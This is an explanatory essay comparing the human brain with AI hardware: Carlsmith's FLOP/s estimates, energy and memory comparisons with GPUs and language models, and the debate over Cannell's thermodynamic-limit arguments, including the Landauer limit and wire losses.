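Brains don't come with specification sheets, so researchers compare them with computers by estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate this. The mechanistic method counts the signals in the brain and the arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce each one. The functional method takes the computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for computation, and the communication method starts from the amount of communication between neurons.

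Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

These figures estimate how much computation would be enough for a computer to match the brain, not how much the brain performs or the minimum a machine would need. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count gives a number of bricks that is enough to cross the river, but a better design might use fewer.

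### Building the estimate

The main part of the mechanistic estimate covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second arriving at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

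The low and high values are Carlsmith's. The middle column gives the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and the product of these midpoints matches his best guess.

The synapse count assumes about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith gives most weight to energy limits. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption favors a low energy use per spike. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells.

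The FLOP needed for each spike depends on how much detail the model needs. A spike is all or nothing, so in the simplest model the computer adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. A more detailed model follows how the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One published estimate allows 40 FLOP for this, which is within Carlsmith's upper figure of 100.

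Of the three inputs, the FLOP per spike affects the result most, because it varies by a factor of 100, as much as the other two combined. The formula's assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes matters even more. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take about as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron, because a simulation may have to update each neuron many times between spikes.

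| Model of a neuron | Computation | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10^7 FLOP every millisecond | about 10^21 |

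Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he uses the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing.

Carlsmith also allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse for learning. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on activity on both sides of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Some changes are too rare to need much computation. In adult mice, for instance, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappear and form over two weeks. Carlsmith nevertheless considers learning one of the largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it.

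Brains also use slower chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells. These clearly affect behaviour, but a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them, so simulating them should add little to the total. Adding firing and learning to the synaptic estimate roughly triples it, which is a small change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

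### Whether dendrites and molecules compute more

The last row of the table of neuron models is the most direct evidence that the range could be too low. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network, which uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a single cell. At this rate, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's best guess. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough, so these receptors seem to make signals interact in the dendrites in ways that are hard to predict.

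Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could model the neuron. Their network also had to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and the brain's performance may not depend on such precision. A neuron also doesn't necessarily compute as much as the network that predicts it. Carlsmith compares it to a hurricane, which can't do the work of a supercomputer even though predicting it can take one.

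Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, and most of their computation seems to be adding up the inputs on each branch and passing the sum through a simple function. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each function takes 10. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP per step. With ten branches that each handle 100 inputs, it needs 1,120, only 11% more. Even with a separate function for every input, it would need only about 11 times as many FLOP as it would without dendrites.

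This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the computer already processes every input at every step, whereas the main estimate counts only the inputs where a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, so updating 100 branches every millisecond could multiply the computation required by 100 or more.

Other critics think the real computation happens in molecules. One estimate based on protein interactions gives 10^21 operations per second, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Carlsmith replies that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the underlying chemistry.

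Simulations of a group of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals give this reply some support. The neurons produce rhythms that control muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm, so precise biological values don't always matter. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth changes from one mode of operation to another.

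The reply also doesn't show that the signals take little computation to reproduce. A problem with a short statement and a short answer can still take enormous computation to solve. Finding the prime factors of one number about 800 bits long took roughly 900 years of processor time. Neurons probably don't solve problems like this, but nobody has a complete model of even a simple nervous system that could prove this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet no simulated worm behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm.

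So the case for 10^15 FLOP/s rests largely on the success of simple models in the few places where researchers can test them. The molecular estimates show how much computation a simulation could use, not how much the brain's tasks require.

### Checks from vision and language

The functional method avoids most of these questions by starting from what a piece of brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on newer deep-network models of retinal cells are higher, though these models may use far more computation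 than the job requires.

Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation from image recognition. An efficient network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. The estimate assumes that this task is 1% of what the visual cortex does, that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that matching human vision fully would take 100 times as much computation. On these assumptions, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with his other estimates is only weak evidence for them.

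Language models now allow a similar check. A model with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. At the pace of human speech, about 200 words a minute, that comes to less than 10^12 FLOP/s, which is less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess. Fluent writing can therefore take much less computation than any figure in his range. His guess may still be right, because a speaker's brain also sees, controls the body and learns.

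The limit method gives a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the most that an ideally efficient computer performing ordinary FLOP could achieve on 20 watts. The brain may not work in anything like FLOP, so this isn't a strict upper limit on what a computer would need to match the brain.

### Operations per joule

Dividing the estimates by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, with a best guess of 5 × 10^13. The H100's peak 16-bit rate, divided by the 700-watt maximum power that Nvidia lists, is 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. At the 56% utilization reached in *Deep Ignorance*, the figure is about 8 × 10^11.

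| Estimate for the brain | Brain's FLOP/J | Brain's advantage over an H100 at peak | Brain's advantage over an H100 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 0.35 times | 0.6 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times | 60 times |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times | 6,300 times |

The chip is more efficient than the brain at the low estimate of the brain's computation and thousands of times less efficient at the high one. At the chip's peak rate, the two are equally efficient if the brain performs about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the brain is more efficient across most of the range.

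Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic narrow the gap. At peak, Nvidia's B200 performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the rate of both chips. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for synapses. At peak, a B200 using 8-bit arithmetic would perform about one-eleventh as many operations per joule as the best guess for the brain.

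Olin-Ammentorp makes a similar comparison, counting one operation for each spike at a synapse and assuming an average of 0.7 spikes per second. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. His range is narrower than Carlsmith's because he doesn't allow for more complex synapses.

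These ratios hold only if the chip skips silent synapses, as the estimate for the brain does. Ordinary GPUs are built for dense arithmetic and handle scattered activity poorly. A GPU that had to update every synapse each millisecond would fall behind the brain by at least another factor of 1,000. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 compute only when a spike arrives, but they need algorithms designed to work that way, as Zador, Fellous and colleagues note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026).

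### Memory

The gap in memory is clearer. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, as Bartol and colleagues estimated from synapse sizes, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The chip with the most memory in Olin-Ammentorp's survey has 288 gigabytes, so the brain would hold about 200 to 2,000 times as much.

How many bits a synapse stores is uncertain. Other work that Carlsmith cites puts it at 1 bit or 0.25 bits. At 0.25 bits each, 10^14 synapses would hold about 3 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 40 H100s. The figure of 4.7 bits also leaves out differences between synapses that their size doesn't reflect, such as how reliably they release their chemical signal.

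A computer that had to store 59 terabytes would need about 740 H100s, which would draw roughly 500 kilowatts at full power, 26,000 times as much as a brain. Together the chips could perform 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 700 times Carlsmith's best guess, so most of their arithmetic circuits would be idle if the machine imitated one brain at normal speed.

An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory once. According to Zador and colleagues, moving data between memory and processor also takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself. A synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal, so the brain never has to fetch it.

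Storing connection strengths in fixed places also has the disadvantage that a synapse works only for the brain it is in, whereas engineers can copy a neural network's parameters exactly to another machine.

A large data centre has more memory than a brain. A hundred thousand H100s have 8,000 terabytes, over ten times the upper estimate of 590 terabytes for the brain. A capable AI also doesn't need as much memory as a brain has. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, about a fortieth of the lower estimate. The brain's advantage is that it fits so much memory into a small space and can use it on 20 watts.

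### Communication between neurons

Brains use synaptic strengths where they are stored, but they still have to move signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses Lennie's energy figures to estimate that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication. Zador and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit of storing and computing in the same place when they write that it eliminates the overhead of data transport.

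AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares brains with supercomputers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer searches a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. For a brain, the nearest equivalent is the number of spikes that reach synapses:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

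In November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record for a computer, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. This is just above the bottom of the range for the brain and about a thirtieth of the top. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. It expected the price to fall below $100 an hour in 7 to 14 years, but called this highly uncertain.

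The comparison treats a spike as equivalent to one step along an edge, but a spike could carry more information, for example in its exact timing. Points in the test network also have 32 connections each on average, while a neuron has thousands. But the test connects points at random, which should make its edges harder to follow than a brain's connections if many of those are short.

TEPS can also be used to estimate computation. AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s in a small number of computers. If brains had the same ratio, they would match computers with about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's best guess. But there is little reason to expect the same ratio. If a brain communicates more per unit of computation than those machines did, this method overestimates its FLOP/s. Researchers can count spikes without knowing what each one computes, which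 is an advantage of TEPS, but the result still depends on the same uncertain spike rates.

### Energy per word and per task

Comparing brains and machines by energy per completed task avoids having to estimate how many FLOP a synapse is worth. Olin-Ammentorp compares people and language models by joules per word. People in conversation speak at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. For speaking rates from 100 to 300 words a minute, the figure ranges from 12 down to 4 joules.

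For the machines, he uses published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs and assumes two tokens per word. He finds that the models use clearly less energy per word than people do.

That result depends on batching. The next table applies his figure of two tokens per word to measurements of the same 32-billion-parameter model by Verma and by Chung and colleagues.

| Speaker or model | Conditions | Joules per word |
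|---|---|---|
| Person, brain only | 200 words a minute, 20 watts | 6 |
| Person, whole body | 200 words a minute, 100 watts | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B on an H100 | 1 request at a time | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B on an H100 | 64 requests at a time | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B on a B200 | 512 requests at a time | 0.3 |

The model uses a twentieth of the brain's energy per word with a full batch on a B200, but four times the brain's energy with one request at a time on an H100. These figures assume two tokens per word, which is rather high for English, so they probably overstate the machine's energy use somewhat. Cooling and the rest of the server would add to that use, but the total would have to rise twentyfold for the full batch to use as much energy per word as the brain.

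The human figure counts all of the brain's energy, including what a speaker's brain uses to process sights and sounds and keep the body running. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this energy belongs in the total because these functions aren't optional. That is reasonable when estimating the energy a person needs to do the work, but it makes the brain's language circuits look less efficient than they are. Careful writing is slower than speech, so it uses more brain energy per word, or 60 joules at 20 words a minute.

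Comparing energy per word assumes that the words are equally good and leaves out the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. Chung and colleagues measured 95 joules for a conversational reply from Qwen 3 32B and 2,192 joules for a reasoning problem, enough to run a brain for about 5 seconds and 110 seconds respectively. If a person needs ten minutes to solve the problem and the model also gets it right, the model uses less than a fifth of the energy that the person's brain uses. If the model succeeds only one time in ten, it uses more energy per correct answer than the person's brain.

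A language model can use less energy per word than a brain, even though the brain probably performs more operations per joule, because the model does much less computation. At two tokens per word, a 32-billion-parameter model performs about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP per word. In the 0.3 seconds it takes to speak a word, a computer running at Carlsmith's best guess for the brain would perform 3 × 10^14 FLOP, over 2,000 times as many. Much of that difference comes from everything else a brain does, so it doesn't measure how much better the model's algorithms are.

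### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

A data centre that draws a gigawatt serves millions of people, so it is more useful to compare it with all the people who would otherwise do its work than with a single 20-watt brain, as people often do. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains. At 0.3 joules per word, a gigawatt of computing could produce text as fast as a billion people talking at once, though larger models, long reasoning and cooling would reduce that number considerably.

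Zador and colleagues similarly contrast the 50 gigawatt-hours it takes to train a leading language model with the brain's 20 watts, which compares an amount of energy with a rate of use. A brain would take about 285,000 years to use 50 gigawatt-hours. But developers train a model once and then run many copies of it. Spread over 100 million users, the training energy comes to half a kilowatt-hour each, about what a brain uses in a day.

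The comparison is fairer for a machine that works alone, such as a robot that carries its own computer. Each read of its parameters serves only one user, and it can't wait for a batch to fill before it reacts. A brain also handles one stream of experience at a time and responds quickly, and it needs only 20 watts. The same chips could therefore be more efficient than a brain when they run in a data centre, but much less efficient when they run in a robot.

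## Physical theory: how close brains and chips are to the limits

A brain probably performs more operations per joule than today's chips, but how far either could improve depends on the minimum energy physics allows per operation. The one firm result about this minimum is the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information. Much of the argument about brain efficiency is about how far above that limit a practical machine has to stay.

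### The Landauer limit

Picture a bit as a single gas molecule in a box with a removable partition down the middle. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. You could take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A gas of one molecule exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *V* is the volume, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving the volume therefore takes

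work = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

The gas ends no hotter than it started, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. Pushing the piston faster would take more work, so *kT* ln 2 is the minimum.

The same result follows without the gas. Before the erasure the bit could be in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

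1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per erasure, where one eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Twenty watts is enough power for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, and Carlsmith's ceiling for the brain comes from this figure.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit sum and discards the originals, it has turned 16 bits into 8 and must release at least eight times the Landauer limit as heat.

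### Reliability and speed

Real devices keep a bit stable with an energy barrier between its two states, but thermal noise sometimes pushes the bit over the barrier. In the simplest model, this happens with probability e^(−*E*/*kT*) for a barrier of height *E*, so an error rate of α requires a barrier of *kT* ln(1/α).

| Error probability per operation | Barrier at body temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 eV |
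| 1 in 100 | 0.12 eV |
| 1 in 10^10 | 0.6 eV |
| 1 in 10^25 | 1.5 eV |

The first row is the Landauer limit, at which a bit is wrong half the time and therefore useless. A chip with 10^10 transistors that each switch 10^9 times a second would need the reliability in the last row to run for about 12 days between errors. *Brain Efficiency* uses 0.1 eV for unreliable bits (5 times the limit) and 1 eV for reliable ones (50 times the limit).

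Faster switching also wastes more energy. Changing the voltage on a wire means moving charge through a resistance, which turns some of the energy into heat. When the change is gradual, the loss is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so taking ten times as long wastes about a tenth as much energy. Computers switch abruptly and lose nearly all the energy they put into each bit.

DaemonicSigil (2023) objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a machine has to hold the energy of a high barrier but doesn't have to lose it. A careful design could recover most of that energy when it erases a bit, so only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat, even at very high reliability. Cannell replied that every conventional computer, like the brain, loses the whole amount. Both are right about the physics, but they disagree about which machines belong in the comparison.

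### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to computations that erase information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its output. A computer built from reversible gates would fill up with intermediate results, but it could copy out its answer and then run the calculation in reverse to clear them. In principle, its energy use per step could be as close to zero as you like if it ran slowly enough.

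Cannell's objections to reversible computing are practical. A reversible computer needs room to store its intermediate results. It also has trouble with errors. A conventional chip uses energy to reset its signals to clean values at every step, which removes small errors before they grow. In a reversible computer the errors build up, and correcting them requires erasing bits, which the design is meant to avoid. He expects such machines to be large, slow and very sensitive to disturbance, and wrote in 2023 that hardly anyone besides the engineer Michael Frank and a few students was working on them. These are good reasons not to expect reversible computers soon, but they don't establish a minimum energy per operation, because the energy needed to correct errors depends on how often they happen.

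Reversibility also weakens Carlsmith's ceiling, which assumes that each FLOP erases at least one bit. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considered whether the brain could avoid this erasure, and consulted physicists including Jess Riedel, David Wolpert and Jared Kaplan. He judged it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the ceiling. Brains are warm and wet, and their known signalling steps all give off far more heat than *kT*, so they are unlikely to compute reversibly.

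### Cannell's estimate

*Brain Efficiency* sets reversible machines aside and estimates the least energy a conventional machine would need to do what a brain does. The estimate has two parts, one for wires and one for synapses.

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiny tiles that pass a bit along, where each tile uses as much energy as a fresh bit. The tiles can't be much smaller than the quantum wavelength of an electron, which is about 1 nanometre at 1 eV. A reliable signal therefore takes about 1 eV, or roughly 10^-19 joules, per bit per nanometre. That is 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit over a millimetre, or about 10 femtojoules with unreliable bits and a lot of error correction. Wires on real chips use about this much, which Cannell took as strong support for the model.

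His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres (10^18 nanometres) of axons and dendrites, and he assumes that they carry 10 bits a second on average.

For synapses, he treats each incoming spike as a multiplication of the signal by the synapse's strength. The brain does this in analog form, by letting a certain number of charged particles through. If *n* particles cross on average, random variation changes the number by about √*n* each time, so a receiver can tell apart only about √*n* different levels. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, and therefore

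*n* ≈ 256² ≈ 65,000 particles.

One multiplication uses about 6,500 eV, or 10^-15 joules, assuming 0.1 eV per elementary step. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 such multiplications a second.

| Part | Calculation | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | 10^18 nm × 10 bits per second × 10^-20 to 10^-19 J | 0.1 to 1 W |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second × 10^-15 J | 0.1 to 1 W |
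| Total | | 0.2 to 2 W |

Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times this total. A figure of 20 watts would make it 10 to 100 times the total. He concludes that the brain is "at or within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" of the limit for its size.

The words "for its size" matter because the wire estimate takes the brain's layout as given, and a different layout can change energy use enormously. Cannell calculates that a GPU fetching 10^15 bits of synaptic strengths from memory 3 centimetres away would use 3,000 joules per network update, or 300 kilowatts at 100 updates a second. The brain is well designed in this respect, because it sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data.

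### Half a million times, or ten times

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes his argument that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. By contrast, ATP synthase, the ancient enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient.

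The two men's estimates differ mostly because they divide by different quantities. If a brain spends 10 watts on 10^15 synaptic operations a second, each operation uses 10^-14 joules.

| What one synaptic operation is worth | Minimum energy | Brain's actual use, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 J | about 3 million |
| An analog multiplication at 8 bits | 10^-15 J | about 10 |

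With 10^14 operations a second, both multiples are ten times higher. The two men's figures are therefore compatible.

Cannell's best point against Yudkowsky is that a millionfold improvement would leave 10^-20 joules for each synaptic operation, enough to erase three bits. No conventional device could multiply two numbers and send the result anywhere with that little energy. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a poor guide to the next few generations of chips, though an improvement that large could still be physically possible.

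### The objections to the wire model

The critics' main objection on wires is that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space at constant speed, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Steven Byrnes (2023), who trained as a physicist, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that an ordinary metal wire does not behave like a row of tiles. If a chip raises the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. No part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour, so nothing has to copy or erase a bit from one nanometre to the next, and the Landauer argument does not apply.

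He explains the cost of real wires by a mismatch in voltages. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because a smaller voltage leaves a barrier that too many electrons cross by accident. A signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use

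(500/0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times

more energy than they need to.

Byrnes's account also explains why Cannell's numbers fit real chips so well. A wire stores charge in proportion to its length, and by Byrnes's rough estimate, switching it at 500 millivolts uses about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is the bottom of Cannell's range. On this account the agreement is a coincidence, as Byrnes says, so it isn't evidence that future chips can't do better.

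*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reprints a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr. A commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long, fed 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, loses roughly nine-tenths of that power as heat. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise), gives about 160 billion bits a second for the signal that arrives. The loss is about 0.9 watts divided by 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second and 100,000 millimetres, or 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

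Cannell replied that he had meant the limit to apply to wires packed as densely as possible, and that he regretted calling it "fundamental". A bigger wire can use less energy to carry each bit, but it takes up more space, and cables nearly 3 centimetres thick would not fit inside a chip. He sees the same trade-off in the brain, where the thinnest axons use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre and thick, sheathed ones use about a twentieth of that. Evolution and engineering seem to have reached similar combinations of size and energy use with different materials, which he takes as evidence that the trade-off is hard to escape.

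That claim is easier to defend but much weaker. Two kinds of device that both charge and discharge their wires could easily have similar efficiency without being near any limit.

Reducing wire losses below present levels is still hard. Byrnes lists several ways to bridge the voltage gap, including tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor, and mechanical switches that hold a charge of hundreds of electrons and so respond to a much lower voltage. Some have worked in the laboratory, but he isn't confident that any will reach commercial chips. Optical links are another possibility. One analysis found a path to on-chip links that use about 1 femtojoule per bit at any distance, which would use less energy than Cannell's wires over distances greater than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that links longer than 100 micrometres make up about half of a chip's wiring, so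 replacing those alone would save no more than about half the energy.

### How precise a synapse needs to be

The synapse half of the estimate drew less attention than the wire half, but it depends at least as much on one assumption, that the machine multiplies in analog form. DaemonicSigil pointed out that machines don't have to multiply this way. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so even discarding both takes only about 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the random noise in analog signals is useful to the brain, a machine could add it without using extra energy, because taking in random bits from warm surroundings reduces the energy needed.

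Cannell replied that this leaves out how multipliers work. A digital multiplier contains many switches and wires, and a conventional one loses energy in each. He estimates that digital and analog designs need about the same amount of energy at 8 bits. This is reasonable for conventional hardware, but the two sides are again describing different machines.

Comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) raised a harder question for Cannell. Each spike releases about 10,000 signalling molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back, so how could the brain be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit? Cannell answers that the large numbers of molecules and ions provide precision. Experience with machine learning suggests that a network needs about 8 bits to store each connection strength, because learning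 adds up many small, noisy corrections.

But he adds that a network can get by with 4 bits or slightly fewer when it uses those strengths. The number of particles grows with the square of the number of levels, so a 4-bit synapse needs 16² = 256 particles instead of 65,000. The minimum power for all the brain's synapses then falls from 0.1–1 watt to 0.4–4 milliwatts. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues inferred from synapse sizes, it falls by a factor of about 100.

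Cannell allows for synapses of varying precision, and argues that the few very precise ones would dominate the average. Each spike may also have to adjust the stored strength, which could require more precision than reading it. Still, nobody has measured the precision that a typical spike requires, and the estimated minimum varies by a factor of 250, which is too much to support a claim that synapses are within a factor of ten of it.

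### Size, speed and cooling

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and so would use less energy. Cannell estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than its parts require, and gives heat as one reason it isn't smaller. *Brain Efficiency* models the brain as cooling by radiation from its surface. In that model, ten watts spread over a hundredth of a square metre would heat the brain to about 90°C. A brain one-tenth as wide would have one-hundredth of the surface area. Since radiated power grows as the fourth power of absolute temperature, that temperature would be 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as high, which is nearly 900°C.

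Brains cool through blood flow rather than radiation, however, and by the earlier estimate from oxygen use, the blood warms by only about 0.4°C. One critic argued that a smaller brain might run no hotter. If every dimension halves, the wires are half as long and use half the power. The surface area falls to a quarter, so twice as much heat must cross each square centimetre, but the heat has half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference moves it twice as fast. Cannell objected that the amount of coolant you can pump through also falls with the surface area, by a factor of four, while the heat falls only by a factor of two.

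He has a point about animals, which have to cool their brains with blood at body temperature. Engineers can use a colder coolant and let it warm up more. Water that enters at 1°C and leaves at 31°C carries about 75 times as much heat per litre as blood that warms by 0.4°C. Cooling may well help explain the size of human brains, but it doesn't limit machines to a comparable degree.

Shrinking the brain would also save less energy than it seems to, on Cannell's own figures, because the energy synapses need doesn't depend on the brain's width. If wires and synapses each need at least 1 watt, a brain one-tenth as wide would need at least 1.1 watts instead of 2.

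Heat does become a problem for machines at higher speeds. A device with the brain's structure and energy per operation would use 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion, and all the heat would have to leave the same small volume. Cannell argues from this that the brain's slowness is a good design choice, because a machine with a fixed power supply can have either a large memory that it uses slowly or a small one that it uses fast, and learning requires a large one. But an AI developer with a power station need not stay within 10 watts, and may be willing to use a thousand times the power for a mind that thinks a thousand times faster.

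### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge the physics, so in 2023 he offered the prize for checking it. He promised to reward contributions that advanced the technical argument on either side. At the time, he thought DaemonicSigil's reply had resorted to speculating about exotic machines.

More than a hundred comments later, he had changed his mind. The award post names Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes as winners, who each received $150, partly from Cannell. It also singles out spxtr's cable, which Erdil had first suggested as the sort of case that could settle the matter. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, now wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid", or at least needed a much fuller statement and peer review. He still thought many of the points about trade-offs in brains and chips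 were sensible and important.

A self-described layman's verdict is weak evidence by itself, but the cable calculation is stronger because it uses only textbook formulas and leaves a margin of a factor of more than 100.

### Where the brain's energy goes

Measurements of real brains support Cannell's claim that communication dominates energy use. In their 2021 paper *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert calculated how the cortex divides its supply of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Long-distance communication, which includes spikes and the release of signalling molecules, takes about 3.5 watts. Computation, which they define mostly as a neuron combining its inputs, takes about 0.1 watts.

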